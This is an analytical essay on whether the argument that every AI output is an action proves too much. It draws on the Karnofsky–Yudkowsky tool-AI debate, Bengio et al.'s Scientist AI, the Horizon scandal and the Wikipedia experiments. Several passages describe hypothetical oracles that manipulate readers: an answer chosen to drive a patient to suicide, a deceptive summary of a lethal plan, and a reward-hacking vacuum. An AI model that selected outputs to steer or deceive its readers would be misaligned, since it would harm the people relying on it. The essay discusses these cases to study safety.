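# Does the claim that all AI outputs are actions prove too much?

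## The argument that every output is an action, and the charge that it proves too much

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and what might prevent it. One of its oldest proposals is to build information-only systems. Such a system would answer questions, make forecasts or draw up plans, and people would decide what to do with the results. It would not send emails, place orders or move machinery, so it would affect the world only through the people or machines that read its output.

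An equally familiar reply to the proposal is that people act on what they read, so a system that supplies their reading changes the world through them. On this view, the system's answers are actions, and it shares the dangers of an agent, a system that chooses what to do because of the outcomes it expects. We can call this the outputs-are-actions argument.

The objection is that the argument proves too much, because it seems to apply to things that hardly anyone counts as dangerous machines. An engineer reads a figure off a calculator and orders that much steel. Encyclopedias, search engines and weather forecasts also change what their readers do. If changing the world through readers is enough to make a system dangerous, all four are dangerous, which looks plainly wrong.

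### Karnofsky's tools and Yudkowsky's reply

The terms of the debate come mostly from a 2012 exchange. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wrote a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on the risks of machines more intelligent than people. In a part of it that reappeared on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), he objected that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

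His example of a tool was Google Maps. As he described it, the program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one in a form that a driver can easily read. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. The program has no single quantity to maximize, so, he wrote, "it has no reason to try to 'trick' me".

Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent as two short lists of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given the available data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool displays the calculation, including the action, its probable results and the alternatives that also scored well. The tool is not instructed to maximize anything through the display, so he saw no reason to expect the display to deceive. He did expect mistakes, such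 as a tool misinterpreting a question and ranking the wrong option first. He also thought that practically all existing software could run this way, and that people should expect the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Karnofsky distinguished tools from oracles. An oracle is an AI built only to answer questions; the name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI*. The oracles Karnofsky had read about were agents with goals, and their builders either confined them or tried to give them the goal of answering helpfully. His tool had no goal. Tools and oracles are both information-only systems, and the argument about outputs applies to both.

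Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He thought the distinction sounded clear only when stated in English. A person can follow an instruction like "describe the consequences of this action to the user", but a program needs a rule for choosing which possible description to display. In Yudkowsky's attempt at such a rule, the program models the user and the universe, predicts how closely the user's beliefs will match the facts, and selects among possible "explanation-actions" on that basis. What the program displays then depends on a prediction about the user, a dependence Karnofsky had wanted to rule out.

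Printing the raw calculation doesn't avoid this problem. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a pawn move, the full answer is a search tree of billions of move sequences. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence on the grounds that it will produce a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. After a dozen answers they have to take on faith, users will ask for plans they can understand, and the program will again need a rule for what counts as a good explanation.

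Yudkowsky tried out several rules. A program that scores its answers on the accuracy of its predictions might display a prediction that the reader's own response will make true. Scoring the goodness of the outcome could favour a falsehood, if believing it leads the reader to bring about whatever the program counts as good. A rule that scores the user's happiness creates pressure to talk the user into taking drugs. He did not claim that any one of these failures was certain. His point was that "Just make suggestions—don't do anything!" is "just more English" until someone specifies what selects the suggestion. (Karnofsky had sketched a planning system in a few lines of pseudocode, and Yudkowsky's reply picks at that too.)

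The two men did not come to agree. In the comments, Karnofsky maintained that ordinary software developers had dealt with such problems many times. He could not make sense of a dump of Google Maps' calculations, for example, but its interface lets him understand the route. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is nowhere near as complex as the human brain. He also distrusted arguing from resemblance, since everyone can choose a favourite comparison, and called it "reference class tennis". In 2016 Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he had co-founded, that he had once thought the tool-agent distinction a strong candidate for explaining why AI experts seemed unworried, but that getting to know the field had changed his mind. This was a change of mind about the experts' reasons, and it does not settle whether the distinction itself holds up.

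### The argument in premises

Written out, the outputs-are-actions argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system's outputs change the world through the people or machines that read them.
2. Whatever produces changes in the world acts.
3. Whatever acts carries the dangers of an agent.

Therefore, an information-only system carries the dangers of an agent.

The conclusion follows if "acts" means the same thing both times it appears, which is open to doubt. Yudkowsky never wrote out the argument in this form, and only part of it is his.

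He does rely on the premise that outputs change the world through readers. He reduces a planning oracle to a program with a webcam for input, a monitor for output, and criteria defined over "the monitor, the humans looking at the monitor, and the rest of the world". In each failure he describes, someone reads an answer and does something because of it.

Two of the claims, that whatever produces changes in the world acts and that whatever acts carries the dangers of an agent, are reconstructions. His phrase "explanation-actions" comes nearest to the first, but he applies it to explanations that a program selects for their predicted effect on the user, not to every program whose output somebody reads. On the second, he defended the narrower claim that people building a planning oracle would meet many of the same problems as people building an agent, such as how to locate the user inside the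 system's model of the world, and would need the same skills to solve them.

Other writers have come closer to the general version. Steven Byrnes's 2019 post *In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research*, which he has since partly disowned, proposed a rule that an AGI may do nothing except output pixels to a screen. A commenter answered that a system under this rule could do nothing at all, because it also has to change the voltages in its transistors, the electromagnetic field around the monitor and the synaptic firings of the person reading it. On this reading, any physical effect breaks the rule, whether on a transistor or a reader's brain, so a pocket calculator would break it too.

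Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) applies a similar thought to Karnofsky's own example. Google Maps and Waze, another navigation app, only list routes, but countless drivers follow them, and this changes the traffic. Directions that suit each driver separately can make driving in an area worse for everyone. Branwen mainly argues that agents will outcompete tools, but the traffic case is good evidence for the premise about readers. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because a traffic jam that nobody intended and no program selected, though a real harm, differs from the dangers people have in mind when they worry about agents.

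The argument still comes up because people still propose non-agentic AI. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe Scientist AI, a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals, and hold that understanding is intrinsically safer than acting. When a summary of the paper appeared on LessWrong, one commenter doubted that the line between the two was so sharp. The commenter wrote that anyone could train a system to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would be an agent only because people label its outputs "moves". *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also raises the old worry and refers readers to blog posts Yudkowsky wrote more than ten years earlier.

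### What it is to prove too much

An argument proves too much when the same reasoning, applied to another case, would establish something plainly false. Suppose a father will not let his daughter walk to school because something might happen to her on the way. Something might also happen to her in the car, in the classroom or on the sofa at home. If his reasoning were sound, it would rule out all of these too, but she has to be somewhere, so the reasoning must be faulty. This objection does not identify the fault or show that the walk is safe, since there may be a bad crossing on the route that he has not mentioned.

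Someone argues that *x* has property *G* because it has property *F*. The objector replies that this proves too much, because some *y* has *F* just as clearly and obviously lacks *G*. Having *F* is therefore not enough for having *G*, whether or not *x* has *G*. Here, *x* is an advanced information-only AI system, *F* is changing the world through readers, *G* is carrying the dangers of an agent, and *y* is a calculator. The objection fails if the calculator lacks *F* or has *G*.

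The father can respond in three ways, and so can a defender of the argument about outputs.

He can accept the odd result and say that the car and the sofa are risky too, and that people should admit it. Similarly, a defender of the claim that every output is an action can grant that calculators carry the dangers of an agent to some very small degree. This is consistent, but if even a calculator has these dangers, the fact that an AI system has them is no longer a reason for alarm. The defender then needs a further argument about how large they are.

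Or the defender can reject a premise and give up the idea that the mere possibility of harm is a reason to forbid something. He would have to drop either the claim that anything that changes the world acts or the claim that anything that acts is dangerous in the way agents are. The original argument needs both claims to reach its conclusion.

His remaining option is to add a condition that separates the walk from the sofa, such as crossing a main road without traffic lights. Defenders of the argument about AI have suggested similar conditions. One is capability, meaning what a system can work out or produce. Another is optimization over downstream effects, which means choosing or training outputs according to what they cause after someone reads them. A third is reach, meaning how many people read the outputs and how much they rely on them. The added condition has to make harm more likely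 or worse. One chosen only to exempt calculators would not repair the argument.

I don't think Yudkowsky's complaint about reference classes answers the proves-too-much objection, though both involve comparing advanced AI with simple software. Yudkowsky was protesting against predictions that advanced AI will behave a certain way because existing programs do. Karnofsky's appeal to existing software was a prediction of this kind, although it is also the nearest thing in the exchange to the proves-too-much objection. Someone who raises that objection predicts nothing about advanced AI, and may well think it extremely dangerous. They bring up calculators because the argument's premises, as written, apply to calculators.

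### A strong conclusion and a weak one

How serious the objection is depends on whether the argument about outputs is meant to support the strong conclusion that an information-only system is as dangerous as an agent, or the weak conclusion that producing only information does not guarantee safety.

The strong conclusion covers every information-only system, so one harmless example, such as a pocket calculator, refutes it. The weak conclusion is only that being information-only does not guarantee harmlessness, so harmless examples do not refute it. Applied to an encyclopedia, it implies that being an encyclopedia does not guarantee harmlessness. Any publisher of medical books already believes this, and it is true, because a misplaced decimal point in a dose can kill a patient. The objection fails here because it needs to derive something plainly false.

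The weak conclusion also needs less support. It requires only that outputs change the world through readers and that some of those changes can do harm, whether or not an output is an action.

Most of the writers in this debate hold the weak conclusion. Yudkowsky granted that Karnofsky's proposal "might be the right suggestion", and he thought specialists should assess the difference in risk between routing plans through people and letting a system act. Proponents of information-only systems accept the weak conclusion too. Bengio and colleagues, for example, call for further measures to stop people from misusing Scientist AI. An earlier paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom takes a position that fits the weak conclusion but contradicts the strong one. It discusses how an oracle might exploit the psychological weaknesses of its questioners, but according to the wiki entry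 it still concludes that oracles are probably safer than AGIs that are free to act.

Armstrong came closer to the strong conclusion in *Tools versus agents*, his own answer to Karnofsky, where he judged a tool AI "slightly safer than a free agent AI, but not by much". But his argument does not use the three premises. He assumes a superintelligent system and points out that its best plans would be long sequences of steps that no human could evaluate directly, so people would have to rely on its summaries. If a good summary is one that future humans would agree was good, then a plan to kill everyone, summarized as "cure all humans", might rank highest, depending on how the designers define agreement. Whether or not this argument is convincing, a calculator is not a counterexample to it, because calculators are not superintelligent and nobody scores their answers by how people react.

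### Error, misuse and steering

Information can do harm by three routes, and it helps to keep them apart when someone speaks of "the dangers of an agent".

An error is a wrong answer that somebody believes, as when a navigation program directs a driver at night to a bridge that closed the week before. Karnofsky conceded that tools could make such errors when he said that they might misinterpret a question.

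Misuse happens when someone uses a correct answer to do harm. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a person who asks Scientist AI how to build a dangerous new weapon. Branwen reports that Bostrom makes the same point about an oracle that its builders have successfully confined. Greater accuracy does not prevent misuse and may make it worse.

Steering means selecting an answer for its effect on the reader. In Yudkowsky's illustration, which he adapted from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and unavoidable. The patient believes it and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the prediction correct.

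The wording of an answer does not show which route produced it. A faulty diagnostic program could print the same sentence about the same patient through error. The difference lies in why the system produced the sentence. If the patient had been going to seek a second opinion in response, the faulty program would still have printed it, but the system in Yudkowsky's illustration would have had reason to print something else.

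Error and misuse are enough to establish the weak conclusion, and both happen with reference books. The strong conclusion depends on steering, because steering is what Karnofsky denied of tools and is the route that most resembles what an agent does. But the three premises don't cover how a system selects its outputs, and the fact that people act on a system's answers does not show that the system chose those answers because of what people would do.

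## What "action" means in the argument

The outputs-are-actions argument is valid only if "acts" means the same thing in both premises that use it, and the word could mean at least three things.

- In the effect sense, a system acts if its output has effects.
- In the selection sense, a system acts if it compares several possible outputs and picks one.
- In the purpose sense, a system acts if it picks its output because of the effects that output will have.

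A system that acts in the purpose sense also acts in the selection sense, and almost anything it shows a reader will have some effect. But a system can have effects without selecting anything, and it can select an output on grounds unrelated to effects.

This looseness is older than AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a very broad sense in which agency is almost everywhere, because things act on each other whenever one causes a change in another. Acid acts on metal in this sense. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, intentional action, which most of them tie closely to acting for a reason. The effect sense applies the broad usage to outputs. The purpose sense is about as close as we can get to the narrow usage without first deciding whether machines have intentions.

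### A thermometer, a calculator and a chess program

A parent puts a glass thermometer under a child's tongue, reads 39.5 degrees and phones the doctor. The thermometer affects the parent, so it acts in the effect sense. It does not act in the other two senses, because it does not compare the other heights at which the liquid could have stopped, and the child's temperature alone determines the reading.

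*Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Displaying something on a screen counts as acting. Russell and Norvig say that, by this definition, we could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" when someone keys in 2 + 2. They add that this analysis "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator", and that the notion of an agent is a tool for analysing systems and does not divide the world into agents and everything else.

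They are right about the calculator, since anyone who knows arithmetic can already predict the display. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the standard theory of action also require the thing to have the right kind of internal states. Saying that the calculator wants something meets neither condition.

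Some calculating procedures do select, though. Suppose a program finds the square root of 1,369 by trial. It squares 36 and gets 1,296, which is too low, then squares 38 and gets 1,444, which is too high, and picks 37. Because it compares candidates and picks one, it acts in the selection sense. Its choice depends only on arithmetic, not on anything about the person waiting for the answer.

A typical chess program goes further. It lists the legal moves, works out how the opponent might reply to each, scores the resulting positions and plays the move with the best prospects. It therefore selects moves because of their effects, and some of those effects even depend on a reader, since the opponent has to see the move before answering it. But the program's model of the opponent contains only legal chess moves, so it acts in the purpose sense only within the game. It would play the same move even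 if the opponent were about to burst into tears or lose a large bet.

### The premises under each sense

If "acts" has the effect sense throughout, the argument is valid, and the claim that whatever produces changes acts is true by definition. But the claim that whatever acts carries the dangers of an agent now covers thermometers, which don't have those dangers. A defender can weaken this claim to "whatever acts can do harm", which is true. The argument then reaches only the weak conclusion that information-only systems can do harm, as can a thermometer that reads two degrees low. The word "acts" adds nothing to that conclusion.

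If "action" means selection, then not everything that produces changes acts, since the thermometer produces changes without selecting anything. We could restrict the argument to systems that select, which would still include many AI systems. A language model, for example, assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually picks one of the likelier ones. But the square-root program also selects, and it is not dangerous in the way people fear agents are.

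The purpose sense makes the premise that whatever acts is dangerous much more plausible. *Intelligent Agents* describes a robot vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it picks up. Its best strategy is to clean the floor, dump the dirt back out and clean it up again. Choosing by outcomes produces this kind of trouble, and a cleverer machine with more resources could produce worse. Even so, the premise is too strong as written, since it would make chess programs dangerous. Most things that produce changes also don't act in this sense. So to apply the argument to an information-only AI system, someone would first have to show that the system picks its answers for their effects, which is what Karnofsky denied of tools.

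The argument is valid but weak if "acts" keeps one meaning throughout. It looks strong only when the meaning shifts from having effects, in "whatever produces changes acts", to having a purpose, in "whatever acts is dangerous". This is equivocation. Similarly, "a river runs" and "whatever runs has legs" don't imply that a river has legs, because "runs" means something different in each.

The shift in meaning is easier to miss with AI because the selection sense lies between having effects and having a purpose. People grant that an answer has effects. They then notice that the system chose the answer from many possible ones, and "chose" suggests a purpose. The textbook's definitions also make the shift easy. Its definition of an agent counts displaying on a screen as acting. Its definition of a *rational* agent, a few pages later, requires the agent to select whatever it expects to score best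 on a measure of how the environment turns out. Both definitions are reasonable, but a program can meet the first without meeting the second.

A defender might reply that people are responsible for many effects they did not aim at. In the encyclopedia's example, someone intentionally turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson hold that alerting the burglar is still something the person does, because it is the same event as turning on the light, and that event was intentional under one description. Perhaps an AI system that answers a question likewise does whatever its answer leads to.

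This reply works only if the system's answering is intentional under some description, and whether it ever is remains in dispute. Even if it is, the reply shows only that the system's actions can have unintended effects. A system that alerts burglars by accident has made an error, but the strong conclusion requires the system to be steering toward an outcome.

### Three pillars of agency

Bengio and colleagues' account of agency explains what the argument leaves out. They describe three pillars of agency (affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence) and treat each as a matter of degree.

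Affordances are the range of things a system can do to change the world. On this account, a person with locked-in syndrome, whose mind works but who cannot move, has none, however intelligent they are. An AI system on an isolated computer still has some, because it interacts with its human operators. Internet access gives it many more.

For Bengio and colleagues, goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. They say a chess-playing AI has it because it prefers winning to losing. They contrast this with a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, trained with log likelihood. Log likelihood scores the program by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct category. If two categories are equally common and the program cannot tell them apart, its best policy is to give each a probability of 1/2, so the scoring favours neither.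 If the builders count one category double, the best policy is to give that category 2/3, which is no longer what the evidence supports. Bengio and colleagues say that a classifier trained this way does have a preference.

Intelligence covers knowledge and the ability to learn, remember and reason with it.

They claim that a system needs all three pillars to pose the danger of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, and that removing any one pillar would deal with most forms of that risk. The chess program has a goal but is harmless because it knows only chess and can only make legal moves. They allow that narrow systems with goals, such as driving software, might be safe to operate if the limits on their abilities are tight enough.

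The ability to change the world through readers is an affordance, and even a thermometer has this affordance to a tiny degree. The outputs-are-actions argument shows that an information-only system has affordances, but not whether it has goals or intelligence.

Bengio and colleagues can therefore call their system's answers actions without contradicting themselves. They write that Scientist AI's "actions" (their quotation marks) consist strictly of computing probabilistic answers. They accept that an oracle's answers affect the world because its users act on them, and that one may even view an oracle as an agent that interacts with its environment indirectly. They would worry if such a system had real-world goals, but they claim Scientist AI would have none. Its answers would then be actions in the effect sense but not in the purpose sense.

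They also try to exclude the selection sense. Given what the system has learned about the world, each question should have exactly one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system would have no alternatives to choose between. There is an exception, which they take seriously. The probability of an answer *Y* given the conditions *X* in a question is

P(*Y* given *X*) = P(*X* and *Y*) / P(*X*).

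If the conditions contradict each other, P(*X*) is zero and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Any number would then satisfy the training objective, and a hidden process in the system could pick the number that suited it. The paper proposes rejecting such questions. It is a research plan, and it acknowledges that a real neural network would only approximate the correct probabilities, so the single correct answer is a property of the ideal system.

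The argument is harder to apply if the pillars are matters of degree. If danger needs all three, a system with no goals at all would not be dangerous. But to judge a system with faint goals and enormous intelligence, we would need to know how the pillars combine, which does not follow from all three being necessary.

### Does calling a classification a move make an agent?

The LessWrong commenter objected to the contrast between the chess player and the classifier. A model that sorts chess moves by quality stays the same whether we call its outputs moves or classifications, so on the commenter's view only the label would make it an agent. The commenter made the same point about language models, which anyone can describe as merely predicting the next word. A description that makes a system sound harmless tells us little about the system.

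Suppose first that the relabelling changes only the description, as when someone renames a column in the program's output file from "classification" to "move". The numbers stay the same, and no one is in more danger than before. If the distinction between agents and other systems depended on such names, it would be worthless, and the commenter would be right to dismiss it. But the same objection applies equally to the outputs-are-actions argument, which relabels outputs as actions. Saying that a calculator acts tells us no more about calculators than saying that a language model merely predicts tells us about language models.

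Usually, though, a person who calls the outputs moves wants to use them to play chess. A few extra lines of code can list the legal moves, use the classifier to score each one, and play the move with the highest score. The result is a chess player, although the model is unchanged. If the code plays the move with the lowest score instead, the same classifier becomes part of a program that loses as badly as it can. So the preference for winning was in the extra code. Bengio and colleagues describe the capacity for a goal as the capacity to choose "between this goal and its negation", and here the added code makes that choice. They recognize the risk that a user could turn their own design, Scientist AI, into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers.

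This answers only part of the objection. A chess move is good to the extent that it improves the chances of winning, so the classifier already contains most of what a good player needs. But a system can report which move would have the best effects without choosing the report for the report's own effects. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) makes a similar distinction in discussing when we could hold an AI system responsible. One condition is control, meaning the agent can carry out the option it judges better. A system that generates the sentence "action A is better than action B" is not doing A or B by generating it.

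The hardest version of the case needs no extra code. A classifier that sorts chess positions into categories such as "best move: knight to f3" is hard to distinguish from a chess-playing network that instantly proposes a move, which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of an agent's policy. The two networks might give the same answer in every position, in which case they would play identically if connected to a board. One might have learned from labelled positions and the other from winning and losing games, but nobody could tell which was which from their moves. The commenter is therefore right to be suspicious of a sharp line, and Bengio and colleagues agree that agency comes in degrees. The commenter thought the paper's proposals probably do push away from agency, but doubted that they would hold up for systems with superhuman abilities.

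*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) offers a reason why such cases are hard to settle. It argues that whether something is an agent depends on a frame, which includes a boundary between the system and its surroundings and a set of variables for tracing causes. Two plausible choices of variables can give opposite answers about whether the system is the source of its own action. In our example, the system only scores moves if we draw the boundary around the classifier, but it plays to win if we include the extra code.

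Because agency depends on where we draw the system's boundary, we cannot assess the danger by deciding whether the model alone is an "agent". We have to look at what people have connected to it and what they do with its answers. It does not follow that the danger also depends on the boundary, since redrawing it does not change which games the program wins.

### When an output becomes an intervention

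In *From Recommender to Actor*, published in *Minds and Machines*, Rashid (2026) asks when a model's output stops being merely informational and becomes an intervention in the world. The paper is about retrieval-augmented systems, which look up documents and use them to compose an answer, and about what changes when they can also call tools. In a typical tool call, the model still produces text, as it does when it answers a question, but it writes the text in an agreed format that other software reads to run the command.

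Rashid's threshold has four criteria: causal efficacy, autonomy, irreversibility and moral salience. *When the Machine Starts to Act*, Rashid's plain-language account of the paper, explains them. The system must be able to change something outside itself, and it must choose how to carry out a task. The results must be hard to reverse and must matter to people or institutions, for example because they affect somebody's rights. Rashid says a system that meets all four has "delegated executable authority".

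A system that recommends a restaurant leaves somebody to decide and to book, while a system with the right tools can compare restaurants, order the food and trigger the payment. Rashid puts great weight on the human interval between knowing and doing, because a person can hesitate then and ask whether to act at all.

None of the four criteria requires the purpose sense of "acts". Autonomy, as Rashid explains it, is close to the selection sense, and the other three criteria concern the effects and how much they matter. A program that misunderstands a request and deletes a hospital's records could meet all four. In the terms of Bengio and colleagues, the threshold mainly marks a jump in affordances. That is sensible, since Rashid is concerned with who is responsible and whether oversight still works, and a careless deletion raises both questions.

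*Never the Number* (2026), a paper on AI systems whose readers take their answers as fact, draws a related distinction between returning a value and acting. A correct figure can later contradict a wrong one, but an executed action has already happened. The paper therefore recommends letting a component that can make things up influence which action a system proposes, but never which action it executes.

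The contrast is real, but it depends on the reader taking some time before acting. *Never the Number* discusses readers who act on an answer without checking it, for instance when using clinical summaries or financial reports. If a nurse reads a wrong dose in a ward summary and gives it at once, any correction comes too late. If the reader is another program that acts on every figure it receives, there may be no time to correct an error, even though the first system still only produces information.

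The threshold also inherits the ambiguity in "acts", because it depends on whether a system can change something outside itself. If changes that result from a reader's decision count, a thermometer passes this first test. Rashid's contrast between advice and execution suggests that they don't count, which would keep thermometers and calculators on the side of advice. But it would also put the system in Yudkowsky's illustration on that side, and that system gets rid of a disease by telling the patient that death is near. It never calls a tool, but it chooses its means, the result is irreversible, and a person dies.

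## Calculators and encyclopedias as counterexamples

The system in Yudkowsky's illustration chooses its sentence based on what the patient will do after reading it. A pocket calculator displays the same total whether the user is ordering steel or checking homework, and a printed encyclopedia gives every reader the same entry. The proves-too-much objection relies on this difference. It also requires that calculators and encyclopedias change the world through their readers as clearly as an AI system would. If their effects were always slight, a defender of the outputs-are-actions argument could answer that the argument was only about large effects.

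A single sum on a pocket calculator has few traceable consequences. But the British Post Office ran a system that was in effect a very large adding machine, and the courts, a public inquiry and the government have recorded what people did based on its totals.

### Horizon

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a computer system that Fujitsu supplied, in about September 1999. Postmasters, who run branches under contract to the Post Office, and their staff used it to record sales and payments. Horizon calculated from those records how much cash and stock the branch should hold, as the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2021) explains. Staff then counted what was there. If they counted less than Horizon's figure, the difference was a shortfall.

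The Post Office's Horizon system handled about six million transactions a day, but Mr Justice Fraser (2019), in his *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, calls its calculations "essentially arithmetical". Fraser was the High Court judge who tried the claims that some 555 people brought against the Post Office. Horizon was also the branch's till, so it did more than supply information, but the harm came through the balance it displayed and what people did in response.

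One fault that Fraser examined shows how a false balance could arise. The Post Office sends cash to branches in pouches, each with its own barcode. When a clerk scans the barcode, Horizon looks up the contents and adds them to the cash the branch should have. For some months in 2010, a clerk who pressed the "Prev" key while scanning could cause Horizon to add the same pouch twice. In one branch this produced an apparent loss of £80. Suppose the till held £2,000 before an £80 pouch arrived. The staff would count £2,080, Horizon's balance would be £2,160, and the branch would appear to be £80 short although nobody had taken anything.

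A related fault let staff enter one pouch at two counters. Horizon stored the time at which a branch accepted a pouch, and before accepting a pouch it looked for a time already stored against that pouch's number. But the programmers had given the number the wrong name in this look-up, so Horizon never found a stored time and treated every pouch as new. The Post Office argued that Horizon would catch such errors automatically, because the cash centre's record of what it had sent would not match the branch's record of what had arrived. Fraser found that Horizon did not always catch them.

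The Post Office corrected the known results of both faults, so there is no reason to blame the faults for any conviction. They are relevant here because their mechanism is simple. The clerk's input and a faulty instruction determined the balance, and nothing in the calculation concerned the person who would read it. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists 29 such faults or groups of faults over nearly two decades, several of which had no effect on branch accounts.

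An expert witness in the same case, Dr Worden, pointed out that an accounting system is meant to track external reality, so someone has to compare the books with the actual cash and stock from time to time. Postmasters did this when they counted their tills. But the Post Office used the comparison backwards. When the count and the balance disagreed, it treated the balance as correct and the missing money as something the postmaster had to explain.

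### What people did with the balances

Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, describes the consequences in the first volume of its report (2025). The Post Office held postmasters liable under their contracts for shortfalls and insisted that the losses were real. Between 2000 and autumn 2013 it also prosecuted postmasters and branch workers in England and Wales, and the authorities in Scotland and Northern Ireland brought similar cases. Prosecutors asserted, explicitly or implicitly, that Horizon's data was wholly reliable.

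In some prosecutions, the only evidence of a shortfall at the branch was Horizon's own balance. The Court of Appeal's *White & Cameron* judgment (2022) calls these "Horizon cases". In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the appellants argued that their convictions had depended on Horizon being reliable when it was not. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

Williams also explains why innocent people pleaded guilty. Prosecutors often charged a postmaster with both theft and false accounting. A competent lawyer would have warned that a theft conviction probably meant immediate prison, while a guilty plea to false accounting, if the prosecution accepted it, would probably bring a suspended or community sentence. So a postmaster who had taken nothing could have good reason to plead guilty to false accounting. Afterwards the Post Office might ask a court to confiscate the supposed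 proceeds, and many of those who could not pay became bankrupt. Some postmasters were shunned by their neighbours, and some moved away.

The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted. When Williams reported in July 2025, about 10,000 people were eligible to claim under the compensation schemes. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports payments of about £1,731 million to more than 14,000 claimants up to 30 September 2026. Families attribute the suicides of 13 people to Horizon's false shortfalls. Williams could not definitively establish the cause of those deaths, but he considers the connection a real possibility.

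Any purposes behind the prosecutions were those of people, and the case involved more than honest readers trusting a faulty machine. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the installation began that Horizon could show losses or gains that did not exist. Williams is satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known it too, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He has left the detailed evidence for later volumes, which he was still some months from finishing when he wrote *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026).

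Nothing about how Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, worked suggests that it had a purpose of its own. Its faults produced illusory gains as well as illusory losses. When it counted a pouch of cash twice, the branch always appeared short, but only because double counting made the expected total too high. Fujitsu fixed the pouch faults by early 2011. If Horizon had been choosing its outputs to make branches look short, it would then have had reason to find another way to do so, whereas correcting an arithmetical fault just removes the fault.

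A rule that only fixed, repeatable procedures may produce figures gives good protection against a system that makes them up, but none against false records. *Never the Number* recommends something close to this rule for systems that answer questions about business records. A model may help a user frame the question, but the step that turns the confirmed question into a database query must give the same query every time, so that anyone can reconstruct how an answer came about. If a record is false, the procedure will return the same wrong total whenever someone asks.

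### Encyclopedias

Writers and editors settle an encyclopedia's text before a reader opens it. Wikipedia complicates this a little, since volunteers keep rewriting it, sometimes because a reader has complained. But an editor still decides on the new wording, and the page does not change in response to what its readers are about to do.

Wikipedia's influence on its readers is hard to measure because its science articles summarize published research, so the two will resemble each other whichever way the influence runs. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, therefore ran an experiment. They commissioned PhD students to write 43 chemistry articles on topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover, as Zastrow (2017) reported in *Nature*. In January 2015 they published a random half of the articles and held back the rest as controls. The published articles drew an average of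 4,400 views a month, according to MIT CSAIL, the computer science laboratory where Thompson worked.

Chemists who later wrote about those topics used language closer to the published articles than they otherwise would have. The effect on any one paper was small, roughly one word in several hundred in related papers by Thompson and Hanley's estimate, and a change of wording doesn't necessarily mean a change of mind. The result is useful because the published articles were chosen at random. A person might have picked the ones most likely to catch on, but a random draw can't favour an article for its expected effects, and the articles still influenced scientists.

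Thompson, Brian Flanagan and other colleagues later ran a similar trial on judges, published as *Trial by Internet* (2022). Irish courts, like those in other common-law countries, rely on earlier decisions. Law students wrote more than 150 Wikipedia articles about Irish Supreme Court decisions, and the researchers again published a random half. Having an article increased a decision's citations in later judgments by more than 20 per cent. Most of the increase came from the High Court, which sits below the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeal, and the effect was strongest where the decision supported the argument the judge was making.

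That pattern could arise because judges found useful precedents on Wikipedia and followed them, or because they had already reached a view and used Wikipedia to find something to cite in support. The trial shows that an article can change which law a court refers to in judgments that other people have to obey, but it cannot show that any litigant won a case they would otherwise have lost.

Encyclopedias can also injure people directly. Wilhelm Winter and Cynthia Zheng, the plaintiffs in the American case *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to help them collect and eat wild mushrooms. In 1988 they went picking and relied on its descriptions to decide which mushrooms were safe. After eating what they had gathered, both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book gave misleading information about how to identify the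 most deadly species.

If the two readers were right about the guide, an error in it harmed them. Its text was in print before they set out and would have been the same if they had left it on the shelf.

Authors often write to influence readers. Someone who prints "do not eat" beside a picture of a death cap wants readers not to eat it, and a dishonest author could write an entry to mislead. Both authors act in the purpose sense described in the previous section, and the book conveys what they wrote. This does not make the book an agent, any more than a poison-pen letter is one. The distinction between author and book will matter for AI systems, whose sentences have no author in the ordinary sense.

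### The same problem in law

Legislators run into this difficulty when they define AI by its effects. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly by its outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Taken alone, the phrase covers Horizon's balances, and also the total on a pocket calculator if someone uses it to order steel.

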